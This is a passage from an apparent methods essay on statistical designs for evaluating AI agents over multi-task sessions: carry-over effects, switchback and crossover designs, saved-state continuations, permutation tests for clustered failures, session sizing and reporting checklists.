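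Some tasks also can't be reordered freely. Froger and colleagues order their SWE-Bench Pro issues by the repository's history. If an agent saw a later version of the code first, it might see the fix for an issue it had not yet attempted. Researchers running a randomised experiment on such tasks have to choose among the orders that leak no solutions and leave every task possible.

### Crossover trials and switchback experiments

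Medical researchers have long dealt with carry-over because patients in crossover trials receive several treatments in turn. The statistician William Cochran formally described carry-over in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025).

An evaluator can compare two versions of an agent by starting half the sessions with version A and switching to B, and doing the reverse in the other half. Suppose B does badly when it comes second. Something A left behind may have harmed it, or B may do poorly in long sessions regardless of what came before. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* that a design like this, with two treatments and two periods, cannot distinguish these explanations. Adding sessions that use B throughout separates them, because the evaluator can then compare B after A with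 B after B at the same point in a session.

Doctors often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout, so that the first can wear off. With an agent, a full reset removes the earlier effects immediately. Where a gap is impractical, analysts may discard the first results after each switch, but *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carry-over lasts. For example, discarding two or three tasks would not have removed the effect of the script that stopped at 130 contacts.

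Finding no significant carry-over is weak evidence that none exists, because tests for carry-over often have too little data to detect it. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 trials, of which four had tested for carry-over and found no significant effect.

Sometimes two versions of an agent have to share a memory, a queue or a set of accounts, so the evaluator can't give each its own sessions. Technology companies face this with prices. If half the drivers in a city work under a new fare, their behaviour affects the other half. In a switchback experiment, the company switches the whole city between fares at random times. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, analyse this design under two assumptions:

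- future assignments do not affect current results;
- only the current assignment and the previous m can affect a result.

The first assumption holds if the agent receives tasks one at a time and does not know which version comes next. It fails if one prompt contains several problems under different instructions, because the model reads them all before it answers. The second assumption is harder to defend for an agent that keeps files or memory between tasks, unless a reset limits how long its state lasts.

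Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give an example with 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks of 1,000. The company picks a fare at random for each block, so it makes only 20 independent assignments. Their test allows for carry-over, at a high price. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks in 20 blocks of ten, picks version A or B at random for each block, and believes that carry-over lasts at most 15 tasks:

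1. Before looking at the assignments, join neighbouring blocks into ten sections of 20 tasks.
2. Keep the sections that used one version throughout, which will be about five.
3. Drop the first 15 tasks of each, because the previous section may still affect them.
4. Compare the two versions on what remains, and repeat the comparison after reassigning whole sections at random.

About 25 of the 200 tasks remain. Five sections have only 32 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, and the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold. Resetting between blocks would let the evaluator use all 200 tasks, provided the goal is to measure a version's performance just after a reset.

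Liu and Zhong also test how long carry-over lasts, starting with the shortest duration and stopping at the first one that the data do not rule out. If the test rejects a limit of five tasks but not a limit of ten, carry-over lasts longer than five tasks and may still last longer than ten.

### Continuing from a saved state

Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can copy the subject. Froger and colleagues do this for training by saving the full state of an agent and its environment partway through a session, then running eight separate continuations from that point.

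Suppose the saved states come from three sessions with different histories, and the agent attempts the same new task 20 times from each state. It succeeds 16, 16 and 8 times. The task is identical, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Variation among the 20 attempts from one state measures chance after a given history. If success rates differ among the three states by more than chance would produce, the excess measures the effect of history.

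This assumes that the copy is complete and that the provider doesn't change the model between runs. Mixing continuations from different states in one schedule protects against changes by the provider. The result also depends on which agent's histories the evaluator saved. In the sessions Froger and colleagues saved, the model had completed only about a quarter of the tasks. A stronger agent would leave different files and fewer mistakes.

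An evaluator can construct an agent's history instead of using whatever history arises. Yang and colleagues define P_q(H) as an agent's expected score on a probe task q after history H, and call performance path-dependent if this score changes with the content or order of H. PATH-Bench repeats a probe around two blocks of tasks that help or harm performance on it. Helpful-then-harmful and harmful-then-helpful sequences contain the same mix of tasks, so a difference in the last probe's score suggests that order matters. The test would be stricter if both sequences used the same ten tasks.

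The design assumes that the probe has no lasting effect on the agent, as in PATH-Bench. In a continuing conversation, the probe would stay in the agent's context, so the evaluator should run it on a copy of the session and then delete the copy.

### Changing one earlier result

The designs above vary the whole history. To find out whether one earlier result matters, the evaluator can change that result and keep everything else the same. Jin and colleagues did this for code by giving agents either correct earlier fixes or the agents' own fixes.

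*The Default Trap* makes a smaller change. It replays the calls in which an agent looks up a customer's account and reverses only the returned list of orders or reservations. Any consistent change in the agent's later choices must then come from the order of the list.

A change to the history can have side effects, such as making it longer. *RoutePrism* (2026), which studies records that an agent's memory loses as the memory grows, controls for this by comparing the effect of restoring a lost record with the effect of adding a similar record that doesn't support the answer. If both help equally, the content of the lost record was not the reason for the improvement.

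This design gives the most direct evidence that one result affects another, but the substitute must differ from the agent's work only in the way the evaluator intends. A professional programmer's reference fix may be tidier than the agent's correct fix, and later tests may fit the reference fix's structure better. An evaluator can reduce this problem by starting from the agent's correct work and adding a single fault.

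The measured effect of a fault also has to be weighted by how often the fault occurs. If a faulty early result lowers later success by 50 points, but the agent produces that fault in only 10% of sessions, the fault lowers later success by 5 points on average.

### A permutation test for clustered failures

When the evaluator has drawn the task order at random, a simple test can check whether failures cluster within sessions:

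1. Count the pairs of neighbouring failures in each session and add them up.
2. Shuffle the results within each session and count again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of counts at least as high as the original, with the original included.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in random order and fails exactly four, all in a row. Four failures can occupy 210 sets of positions, and they are consecutive in seven of those, so the p-value is 7/210, or 3.3%. The test works even if some tasks are much harder than others, because a random order is equally likely to put the hard tasks anywhere. A low p-value points to something that changed during the session. The cause could be carry-over or a slow server, and isolated trials run at the same times can help distinguish the two.

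Shuffling is invalid if someone chose the order. Indent's developers had put similar tests together, so this test would have given a low p-value even though nothing carried over. If the evaluator drew the order at random from a restricted set of orders, the shuffles must come from the same set, and each task must keep its own result when it moves.

If the task order is fixed, the evaluator can repeat the session, shuffle each task's results among the repeats, and check whether the original session totals vary more than the shuffled ones. Suppose an agent passes all six tasks in one session and fails all six in another. Each task has one success and one failure, so there are 64 possible arrangements. Only two produce totals of six and zero, so the p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. Task difficulty and position can't explain the result, because both are the same in every repeat. However, the test misses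 carry-over that happens the same way every time.

Shuffling the labels of two agent versions within a session raises a different problem, because it assumes that the evaluator knows what would have happened under the swapped labels. Suppose some tasks in a session used a new prompt and the rest used the old one. If the prompt has no effect on any task, current or later, swapping the labels of tasks 3 and 4 would leave the results unchanged. But an evaluator usually wants to know whether always using the new prompt would be better than never using it. The two could be equally good even if mixing them does harm, so the recorded results don't determine what a swap would have produced. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) covers the general problem, and the test by Liu and Zhong avoids it by keeping only stretches that used one version throughout.

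### Dividing 400 trials into sessions

Longer sessions leave fewer independent units. With 400 trials, a score near 50% and a within-session correlation of 0.05, the design effect gives these standard errors:

| Tasks per session | Sessions | Standard error of the average | Trials at the last position | Standard error at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 400 | 2.5 points |
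| 10 | 40 | 3.0 points | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 | 10 | 4.3 points | 10 | 15.8 points |

Single-task sessions give the most precise average, but they can't measure how an agent performs on the fortieth task in a session. Ten sessions of 40 tasks each provide only ten trials at that position. Reducing the standard error there to 5 points would take 100 sessions, or 4,000 trials.

An evaluator can learn about late tasks with fewer trials. If performance changes slowly, the evaluator can pool the 31st to 40th tasks from the ten sessions, which gives 100 results and a standard error of about 6 points. Alternatively, the evaluator can save each session after 39 tasks and run ten different tasks, each from a separate copy of the saved session. This takes 490 trials and gives 100 results for the fortieth position, also with a standard error of about 6 points if the correlation is still 0.05.

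For an agent that people will use for about ten tasks at a time, sessions of ten are clearly the best choice, since they add only half a point to the standard error. If people will use it for longer, I would run longer sessions and accept the wider error bar, because even a precise estimate from short sessions doesn't measure how the agent performs over longer use.

 Trials also differ in cost, because an agent late in a long session has to reread a longer history.

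### What to report

Medical journals use checklists for this kind of information. The one by McKenzie and colleagues has 28 items for trials in which groups of patients switch between treatments. It asks for the number of groups, the order of treatments, any washout, the risk of carry-over and the within-group correlations. Most of these have a direct equivalent for agents:

| Item | Example for a coding agent |
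|---|---|
| Reset rules | The conversation and home directory carry over within a session. The repository returns to the correct version before each task. Every session starts with no history and an empty home directory. |
| Task order | Drawn at random for each session from the orders that leak no solutions |
| Session count | 40 sessions of ten tasks, 400 trials in total |
| Resampling unit | Whole sessions, with repeated runs of the same tasks kept together |
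| Shared components | One model version, four machines, one grader and no memory shared between sessions |
| Lost trials | Rerun from the state saved before the task if the machine failed, but not if the agent used too much memory |

The reset rules and the resampling unit need the most detail because "without a reset" and "whole sessions" are ambiguous.

Evaluators can also publish each result with its task, session, position in the session, machine and start time. Other researchers could then recompute the error bars with different clusters and use the correlation between results from the same session to decide how many sessions their own evaluations need.
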